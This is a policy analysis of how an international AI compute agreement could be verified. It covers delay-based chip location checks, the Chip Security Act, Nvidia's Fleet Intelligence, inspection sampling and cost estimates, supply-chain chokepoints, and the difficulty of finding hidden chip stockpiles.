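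### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Between visits, a chip could help to show where it is. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server can be no more than

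d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Each millisecond of delay therefore allows for another 150 kilometres.

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, which has a landmark server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shenzhen. The owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. A relay in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't help, because messages would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

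A slow reply proves much less about where a chip is, and even a nearby chip can reply slowly. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If signing and network traffic took 10 milliseconds, a reply from a chip in the same street as the server would show only that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres. Using more landmark servers would help, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. Placing them close to the large data centres would also help.

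*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says this method is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. It is precise enough for many export-control cases, which depend on which country a chip is in. It would have difficulty distinguishing Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. It also can't show which of two neighbouring buildings a chip is in, so a treaty that names the permitted buildings would still need inspectors.

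A quick reply to a landmark server also doesn't show who is using the chip, what it is running, or whether someone has altered its controls. If someone has extracted the chip's secret key, a computer beside the server could answer in its place, wherever the chip is. Avellar points out that the method reveals little about chips that are being shipped or stored. If one of the most secretive military sites receives its operating licences through a one-way link, its chips can't answer an outside server, so inspectors would have to bring a landmark server into the building.

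Chips could also monitor one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an expert who describes systems that repeatedly check whether their neighbours are still present. These checks show that a group of machines is together but not where it is, so an owner who wanted to cheat would have to move the whole group. They would complement inspections well, because once inspectors had confirmed a cluster's location, the checks could alert them if anyone removed part of it.

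Location checks are cheap compared with inspectors' travel. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that geolocation technologies can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. Avellar proposes using delay checks first and following up anomalies with video or a visit. False alarms would then take up some of inspectors' time, though many of them could use up the budget.

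### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon try some of this on exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. By early December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

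The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or counting advanced AI chips sent abroad, but not necessarily delay checks. A draft filed with the House Rules Committee in July 2025 also allowed periodic on-site audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that any one of these would be enough under the March 2026 text. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could clear out the evidence first. The objection is sound, since Baker's inspections depend on surprise. The March text also gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

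The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

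On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software runs on the owner's servers and sends readings to a service that Nvidia operates, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest generations of chip, it can also check the hardware's identity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system uses communication delays to assess location, but TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not disclosed exactly how it will verify location during audits, or when the requirement starts.

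Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a useful trial, but it covers only a small part of the world's stock, since CoreWeave alone had about five times as many GPUs at the end of 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not announced penalties for those who refuse to comply.

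Neither the act nor the software would be enough for a treaty. Both cover chips outside the United States, but most of the world's AI compute is inside it, and China would be unlikely to accept an arrangement that tracked only the smaller part. The evidence would also go to an American company and the American government. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, with controlled chips, the parties could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that was not at its registered location.

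### How many chips to check

A treaty body can examine only a small part of the installed fleet. The formula for random checks on a census list also applies here. If someone has altered a share f of the chips, inspectors who check n chips at random have a (1 − f)^n chance of missing every altered one. To keep that chance down to 5%, they have to check about 3/f chips.

| Share of chips altered | Altered chips in a fleet of 1,000,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance |
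|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | about 30 |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 |

These numbers assume that inspectors recognise any altered chip they examine and that every chip in the fleet is equally likely to be chosen. The second condition is harder to arrange than it sounds. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 100 data centres, and a government has altered all 10,000 chips at one of them. If inspectors visit ten data centres at random and check 30 chips at each, their 300 checks have only a 10% chance of finding an altered chip, because that is the chance that they visit the altered site. If they instead check three chips at every site, they also make 300 checks but are certain to find one. It is therefore better to spread a given number of checks over more sites. Inspectors should also sometimes return to a site soon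 after a visit, since otherwise the safest time to alter a chip would be the day after they left.

A government that wants to secretly train a large model on declared chips has to alter thousands of them, and each altered chip raises the risk of discovery. The register links an altered chip to its owner and host state, so the government would find it hard to blame someone else. Sampling should deter this cheating if the penalty is serious.

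Sampling is a much weaker defence against the theft of a model, because one compromised device may be enough. If one chip in a million has been altered, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require checking 950,000 chips. Inspectors could also find the altered chip too late, since the thief needs to get the model out only once and replacing the chip afterwards doesn't undo the theft. Misusing or retraining an existing model also takes far fewer chips than creating one.

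Protection against theft therefore has to cover every chip that holds a valuable model. Cameras, power logs and casings that erase their keys can do this. The parties could also keep the most powerful models on a limited number of chips and inspect those much more often. If a model ran on 5,000 chips, inspecting all of them would take not much more work than inspecting a 3,000-chip sample of the whole fleet.

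### What inspections would cost

Baker makes back-of-the-envelope estimates of the cost of inspections to show whether these would be much more burdensome than the IAEA's. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which would have had advanced AI chips. With 1,000 sites, 2,900 inspections a year would allow almost three visits to each.

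The number of objects to examine also looked manageable. Baker estimated that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year. For AI, Baker assumed a deliberately high stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needed between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detection would then take between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. Baker also made the extreme assumption that AI chips produced all of the world's economic output. Inspections that took up 0.006% of chip time would then cost 0.006% of world output, about three times the estimated 0.002% for nuclear inspections.

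The number of checks comes from the formula

checks per year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N),

where p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of chips in the violation, N is the number in the fleet, and F is how many times a year inspectors must repeat the exercise. If a violation lasts only a month, they have to repeat it every month to catch the cheat in time, so F is 12. But finishing the same computation in a month would take twelve times as many chips, which makes each round of checks about twelve times easier. The two effects roughly cancel. What matters is the total number of chip-years in the violation, and a cheat gains little by hurrying.

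The stock of AI chips has grown very fast since 2023, but at about 20 million H100-equivalents it is still far below Baker's assumption. If the stock consisted entirely of physical H100s, catching a violation of 10,000 chip-years would take only about 4,600 checks a year.

Smaller violations are much more expensive to catch. Using the earlier assumption that an H100 spends half its top speed on useful work, the same formula gives these figures for a fleet of 20 million:

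| Size of the forbidden training run | H100-years needed | Checks a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations (about the size of Grok 4) | 32,000 | 1,500 |
| 10^26 | 6,300 | 7,300 |
| 10^25 | 630 | 73,000 |
| 10^24 (the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty) | 63 | 730,000 |

If each check put a hundred chips out of use for a day, as Baker assumed, 730,000 checks would take up about 1% of owners' chip time. Inspections would therefore take up little chip time if the agreement is concerned with runs at today's frontier, but enforcing a limit as low as 10^24 by sampling alone would take up much more. Inspectors could accept fewer checks if tampering left lasting, visible damage, because they could still find the altered chips after the run had finished, although the forbidden model would already exist by then.

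Baker does not estimate how many inspectors an AI agreement would need, but cites an IAEA statement that a full inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. Doing that much work once a year at 1,000 data centres would take 70,000 to 140,000 inspector-days, or 350 to 700 people working 200 days each. Visits that check only a sample should be much shorter. Six inspectors spending three days at each site would take 18,000 inspector-days, or about 90 people, not counting travel and laboratory work.

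Individual sites have also grown. Baker's example of a large training run was Google's PaLM, which used about 6,000 chips for two months. The US Department of Energy's planned Solstice system would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at one site, according to NVIDIA, and the largest known AI site had the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s by mid-2026. Counting every chip at such a site would take longer than it would have in 2023, but random checks would not take longer, because the required sample size depends on the share of chips that have been altered, not on the number of chips at the site.

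The number of sites is much less certain. The roughly 85% of AI chips that Epoch AI's survey did not locate could be in hundreds of buildings or in thousands. If there were 5,000 sites, the same three-day visits would take about 450 inspectors instead of 90. Most of the budget would then go to travel rather than to examining chips. Moving small clusters into larger sites, as Scher and colleagues propose, would therefore probably save more money than a faster test.

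## How can new unrestricted chips be kept out, including from states outside the agreement?

Inspecting installed chips achieves little if factories go on making unrestricted ones. The world's stock of AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace it would double in about eight months. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would therefore follow each new chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

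### Where the production chain narrows

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a silicon disc about 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on it, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The factory cuts the finished wafer into dies, which do the arithmetic in AI chips. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts the die and the memory side by side, usually by a method that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls CoWoS. Other companies test the packaged chips and build them into servers.

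Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only a few firms control each stage. Epoch AI has estimated how much of each stage's output went to the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025.

| Stage | Who controls it | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | No estimate | Machines |
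| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, with about 90% | About 12% | Wafers, and the patterns printed on them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Over 90% by value | Memory stacks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Over 90% | Finished packages |

As the third column shows, inspectors should look hardest at packaging and memory. Most advanced logic wafers become processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so a secret batch of AI dies would be a small share of the total. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's. If 60% of them work, 1% of the world's 2025 supply of advanced wafers, or about 33,000 wafers, would yield roughly 1.2 million usable dies. Packaging that many chips, at about 30 to a packaging wafer, would take 40,000 packaging wafers. That is nearly 7% of Epoch AI's estimate of the 2025 supply, and almost all of that supply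 already had known buyers. A secret order for memory would stand out too, because memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

These bottlenecks depend on how companies design AI chips today. Gaming cards use neither high-bandwidth memory nor this kind of packaging, and a manufacturer could avoid both in a data-centre chip by accepting slower memory.

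A more immediate difficulty is that the draft treaty would start with the United States and China, which together host only a small part of the chip supply chain. ASML is Dutch, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and TSMC does most of its advanced work in Taiwan, so the other governments would have to admit inspectors as well. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, which claims it as a province. But the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's civil nuclear sites for decades even though Taiwan isn't a member, and a chip agreement could use a similar arrangement.

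### Under-reporting at a declared factory

Baker describes three ways for a state to make chips in secret. It could under-report a declared factory's output, install undeclared machines there, or build a factory that nobody knows about.

Under-reporting is the simplest way for a factory to hide chips, because it can run normally while its managers send in false totals. Baker suggests checking output with instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply. A counter on a lithography machine could record every wafer that passes through, but it would also have to record which pattern the machine printed, because the same machine can make phone processors and AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that finished AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, but that memory has not yet been attached when the wafer goes through lithography.

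A second check is to compare what a factory buys with what it reports making. Suppose each chip needs eight memory stacks, and a packaging plant reports making 100,000 chips but has bought 1,000,000 stacks. It should have 200,000 stacks left over, enough for another 25,000 chips, and inspectors can ask to see those stacks. Inspectors can also check timing. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. If a batch of dies hasn't reached a packaging plant after two or three months, inspectors should ask why.

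The third check is perimeter portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch the boundary of a site and examine whatever leaves. The INF Treaty allowed this for thirteen years at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which hold about 900 working dies on the assumptions above, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to examine parcels, bags and scrap bins as well as lorries.

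A factory could secretly keep working dies by reporting them as scrap, because every factory produces some defective dies and outsiders don't know exactly how many. If a factory makes 600,000 dies from 10,000 wafers and reports that 60% work when 65% do, it can keep 30,000 good dies without creating a discrepancy in its wafer counts or purchases. Inspectors would need to see the test results and watch the rejects being destroyed. They would also have to agree on what counts as a reject, since a large die with a few broken units can still run AI models.

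Baker's low estimate of inspection costs assumes that inspectors can measure a factory's output without interrupting production. Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

### Hidden machines and hidden factories

A government could instead declare a factory's output accurately but hide extra machines in it. Inspectors would search for unlisted machines and secret rooms, much as they would at a data centre, and check the gates for incoming machine parts. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the machines as well as the factories. Inspectors would then make random visits to confirm that each machine was still on its registered production line.

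Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper limit on its output. As a rough example, suppose one EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time, and has to expose each wafer 15 times. In a year it could handle

150 × 8,760 × 0.8 / 15 = 70,080 wafers,

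which is enough for about 2.5 million H100-sized dies. The limit is too loose to measure what a factory actually made, since managers could under-report by hundreds of thousands of chips and stay below it. But it shows why a missing machine is more serious than a missing crate of chips. Fortunately, an EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML sells only a few dozen a year and sends its own engineers to install and maintain them. Older lithography machines are much more common, and companies resell them.

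Baker would look for secret factories by using satellites to spot construction, monitoring suppliers' sales, and sending inspectors to suspected sites at short notice. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. That seems right as long as the builder depends on foreign suppliers, since a leading-edge factory needs hundreds of specialised machines and a constant supply of materials.

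The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a useful precedent for monitoring suppliers. According to Baker, Iran had to get a UN commission's approval for many nuclear-related purchases abroad. The IAEA also continuously monitored the places where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors under a chip agreement could monitor factories that make lithography machines in the same way. Wasil and colleagues note that buyers could use shell companies to evade such a system. Monitoring foreign purchases also would not reveal machines that a country makes for itself.

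### China's own factories

China is the most important state that makes its own AI chips. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to sell EUV machines there. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, instead makes AI chips for Huawei on older lithography machines that print the finest layers in several passes. A register that covered only EUV machines would therefore leave out the machines used to make China's own AI chips.

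Outside estimates of how many chips these factories produce disagree. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports in September 2025 said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025, or 50% more than Kessler's maximum. Neither figure measures Huawei's actual output in 2026, and other Chinese companies also design AI chips.

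A 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would be about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about 2% of Koopmanschap and Barten's world total of 20.2 million, but more than twice the number needed to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in two months. A rival could not ignore an uncertainty of even half that amount, because it would still be enough for such a run.

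China and the United States would therefore both have to accept counters, gate checks and searches in the factories on their territory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could make this a hard bargain for Beijing. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but any sale of chip-making equipment would need the unanimous approval of the executive council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might later withdraw from the treaty. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer. The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them. Washington could veto EUV sales to China even after China had joined, and Chinese engineers would have less freedom to develop an alternative. These rules would keep the supply chain easy to monitor but also preserve an American advantage.

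### Between the factory and the data centre

A logic die may go from TSMC to a packaging plant, then to a testing company, a server assembler and a cloud company, often in different countries. Aarne and Petrie propose shipping devices and components between factories in tamper-evident packaging. The sender and receiver could each report the count separately to the treaty body, which could then see at which step a shortage occurred.

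Accurate counts don't help if the buyer is a front company. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die matching one that Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei AI processor. US officials later told researchers that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei through front companies. Because TSMC knew how many dies it had made but not who would end up with them, a treaty body would have to start vetting customers when they order dies.

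Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks foreign buyers of American arms before the government grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. A buyer can still pass all three checks and resell the goods later, as smugglers of AI chips have done on a large scale. Controlled chips would be less attractive to steal, because the factory could ship them without an operating licence. The treaty body could issue the licence only after inspectors had confirmed delivery. Anyone who stole the chips in transit would have to defeat the enclosure before using them.

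### States that stay outside

Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Sales of other chips would need authorisation if the chips were made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. This includes the processors in phones and many ordinary machines. Few governments would want to lose access to these chips, so the rule gives non-members a strong reason to join. Scher and colleagues cite the controls that Western countries coordinated against the Communist bloc during the Cold War as a precedent. They acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it.

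An export ban does nothing about chips that non-members already have. Epoch AI's regional figures suggest that if the United States and China were the only members, about 18% of the world's AI compute (about 3.6 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents) would be outside the agreement. Many of these chips belong to American companies, which the US government could order to admit inspectors, but the host governments might object.

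As with chips in storage, waiting for the remaining chips to wear out is enough only if the agreement's limits move with the frontier, or if restrictions on research greatly slow the improvement in algorithms. If owners lost a fifth of their chips each year and could not replace them, about a third would be left after five years. But if the compute needed to train a model of a given ability kept falling threefold each year, the surviving chips could train about 80 times as many such models as the full stock could at the start.

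People can also use chips in another country remotely. This is easier to handle when a non-member rents chips in a member state, because those chips are already monitored. The draft treaty would allow such rentals but suggests that members could ban them if necessary. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, they list only this treaty as restricting non-members' access to cloud computing.

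It is harder to prevent the reverse case, where a company in a member state rents an unmonitored data centre in a non-member state and trains a forbidden model there. Its government could make this illegal, wherever the chips are, and require banks to report large payments to foreign cloud companies. But the payments need not be very large. Renting the 2,000 H100s that could train DeepSeek-R1 in 46 days would cost about $6.6 million at $3 an hour per chip, and the company could split the payments among several subsidiaries. Monitoring internet traffic would not reveal much either. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which the company could download in about four and a half hours over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second.

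Two of the eight proposals would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Companies in non-member states would not be bound by this requirement, and their governments may welcome the business. Members would have more influence if they offered controlled chips and spare parts to any country that let inspectors into its large data centres, even if it didn't sign the whole treaty. This offer would appeal most to small states that want computing power for ordinary purposes. A government that stayed outside because it wanted to train a forbidden model would probably refuse. Members would then have to rely on sanctions or, as Scher and colleagues propose for the worst cases, action to disrupt the project.

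### Would this still work as thresholds fall?

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that new chips can still be kept under control even as a dangerous training run needs fewer of them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory, so the method doesn't depend on how many chips a violation takes. If tracking failed, governments could halt all production, since only a handful of factories would be involved. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail long before the control of new chips does.

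The argument is persuasive for an agreement aimed at today's largest training runs, provided that every government with an important factory admits inspectors. It is less persuasive for low thresholds, because even very good tracking loses some chips. If factories make ten million chips a year and inspectors account for all but 0.01% of them, 1,000 are missing. That would hardly matter if a violation took 100,000 chips, but it is more than sixty times the 16 H100s at which monitoring begins in Scher and colleagues' draft. A lower threshold would therefore require a proportionally more accurate count. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier at lower thresholds, though they see no particular threshold at which tracking fails.

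They also concede that control over factories weakens, because simpler factories would eventually be good enough. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is about an eighth as fast as an H100, and TSMC made it without EUV machines. The job that would shrink from 2,000 H100s to about 25 in four years could then run on 200 V100s, whose dies would fit on about six wafers. The V100 used stacked memory and advanced packaging, so inspectors could still watch those stages of production, unless the chip's designer managed without them.

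Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a secret factory would always be larger and easier to find than the secret data centre it supplied. This is fair for secret factories, but six wafers could also come from a declared factory that makes car or phone chips. Inspectors would have to extend their checks to every factory of that generation, and many more companies run such factories than can make an H100.

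New suppliers could weaken the claim sooner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. If China could make its own lithography machines, memory and packaging in volume, foreign sales records would no longer show what it could build, and other governments could not halt its production by withholding supplies. Verification would then depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

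## Could a hidden stock of old chips be found?

Controlling factories does not address chips that a government set aside before the census. The absence of such a stock is the hardest of the five claims to verify. For most of the others, inspectors have something specific to examine, such as a list, a shredder or a production line. Here they would have to search a whole country, and if they found nothing, they might have looked in the wrong places.

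An empty search is still worth something, depending on how good it was. Suppose other governments initially put the probability that a state has a hidden site at h, and a search would find such a site with probability d. After a search that finds nothing, the probability should fall to

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd).

If the probability that a hidden stock exists (h) is 20% before a search, and the search would have a 90% chance of finding such a stock, then finding nothing lowers h to about 2%. If the search would have only a 30% chance, finding nothing lowers h to about 15%. The chance that a search would find a hidden stock (d) depends heavily on the size of the site and on whether its chips are running.

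Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for old chips to fail long before the control of new chips does. But they add that if inspectors have new production under control, a hidden stock can't grow, so they need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Running chips and stored chips

Running chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Each H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, uses about 1,450 watts, so running 10,000 of them requires a power supply and a cooling system that few buildings have. Stored chips need no power or cooling, and 10,000 H100s, in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

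Even a purpose-built data centre gives off no such heat until somebody switches it on. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a thermal drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit with cooling equipment already on its roof. The roof was uniformly cold because the unit had no power yet. A thermal image can therefore help show whether a suspected site is running, but not whether it contains chips.

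Satellites and electricity meters are of little use for finding stored chips, so investigators have to rely on purchase records and on people who know where the chips went. But stored chips can't train anything until a government installs them in a building with enough power and cooling, which gives its rivals a second chance to detect them.

The rivals would have to find a hidden stock quickly, because a large training run can be over in two months. By contrast, Baker recounts that the United States first accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia had begun developing the banned missile. That was arguably soon enough, because another five years later Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of them.

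### What analysts can see from above

Analysts looking for data centres in satellite images rely mainly on cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Such a site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Analysts can also look for the heat itself in infrared images or, as Baker mentions, for roofs where snow doesn't build up.

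These signs fade as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes, each a tenth of the one before.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling | Ordinary sites that resemble it | Prospects if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Few | Reliably detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Other large data centres and some heavy industry | Mostly detectable |
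| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor units | Millions of commercial buildings | No distinctive outward sign |

A site of the smallest size fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), an open research project on recognising data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts and included a small university cluster.

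Four sites are too few to show that the classifier cannot detect small data centres. If it had an even chance of spotting each one, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. Its perfect score above 10 megawatts does not show whether it could find deliberately disguised sites.

False alarms are also a problem. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would give analysts about 600 false alarms to investigate in that country alone. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellite images as a first filter, followed by other methods.

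As chips improve, a site below a given limit in megawatts can also hold more computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt site would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and almost 23,000 in 2028. If states delay an agreement, a government could therefore hide more computing power below the same limit.

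Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail, but they still show only the outside. A government can also close its airspace to them, which it can't do to satellites.

### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, but a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. An electricity company could notice a customer with this pattern, even if the building looked ordinary in a satellite image. Using both methods is more effective because a disguise that defeats one may not defeat the other.

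But other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also use power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. US energy officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. To find a 1-megawatt site, analysts would also have to rule out cold-storage warehouses and large supermarkets. Millions of American businesses use about as much power as a 100-kilowatt site would.

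Wasil and colleagues distinguish methods that need little or no access to a suspected state from those that need its approval. Checking electricity records requires cooperation from the utilities, and a government intent on cheating could block that cooperation or falsify the records. A site with its own generators wouldn't appear in those records.

### Purchases, messages and informants

Someone had to buy the hidden chips, and running them also requires buying transformers, cooling equipment and cable. Baker would therefore monitor purchases of data-centre equipment. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system modelled on anti-money-laundering checks, which would track key parts of the AI supply chain for signs that someone was preparing a large training run. Purchase records are particularly useful against stored chips, because investigators can find a suspicious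 purchase years before anyone switches the chips on.

A hidden stock of chips would be hard to find, given that the open-source search located only about 15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers first look for candidate sites in news reports, satellite images and their own earlier work, then use the images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group's warning that some data centres will not appear in any news report, rumour or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Most of these owners weren't trying to hide their sites, so a treaty body searching for deliberately hidden chips would have a harder task.

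Purchase records could also help investigators estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the chips that currently have no known owner, leaving perhaps a million untraced, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could still be larger, because chips that inspectors have not yet counted could be in a secret government building even if their owner is known.

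Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is of limited help because the heavy traffic between chips in a training run stays on the site's internal network, which outsiders can't normally monitor. Traffic entering and leaving the site is modest and intermittent, and a site with no outside connection has none. Calls and messages between the people involved might reveal more.

Satellite images are of little use for underground sites, but investigators could try to detect the vibration of cooling machinery. The instruments have to be close to the site, so they're useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

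Informants could reveal both running and stored chips. If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, a project involving 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, while one involving 20 has an 18% chance. A warehouse needs fewer staff than a data centre, so stored chips are also harder to find this way.

In practice, people don't decide independently whether to report a hidden stock, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. But they note that the programmes are fairly simple, have precedents and could start now. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts, though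 this works only if the staff can't lie convincingly.

### When a government is trying to hide the site

The prospects in the table apply to sites that nobody is deliberately hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government actively conceals a site, other states can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to succeed.

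They acknowledge that they have little evidence. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis by Clymer, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Active concealment could make sites harder to find, but hardly anyone has studied it, so the range from 10,000 to 100,000 is very uncertain. The 10,000 figure is probably best treated as an estimate of what outsiders can find using public images when nobody interferes.

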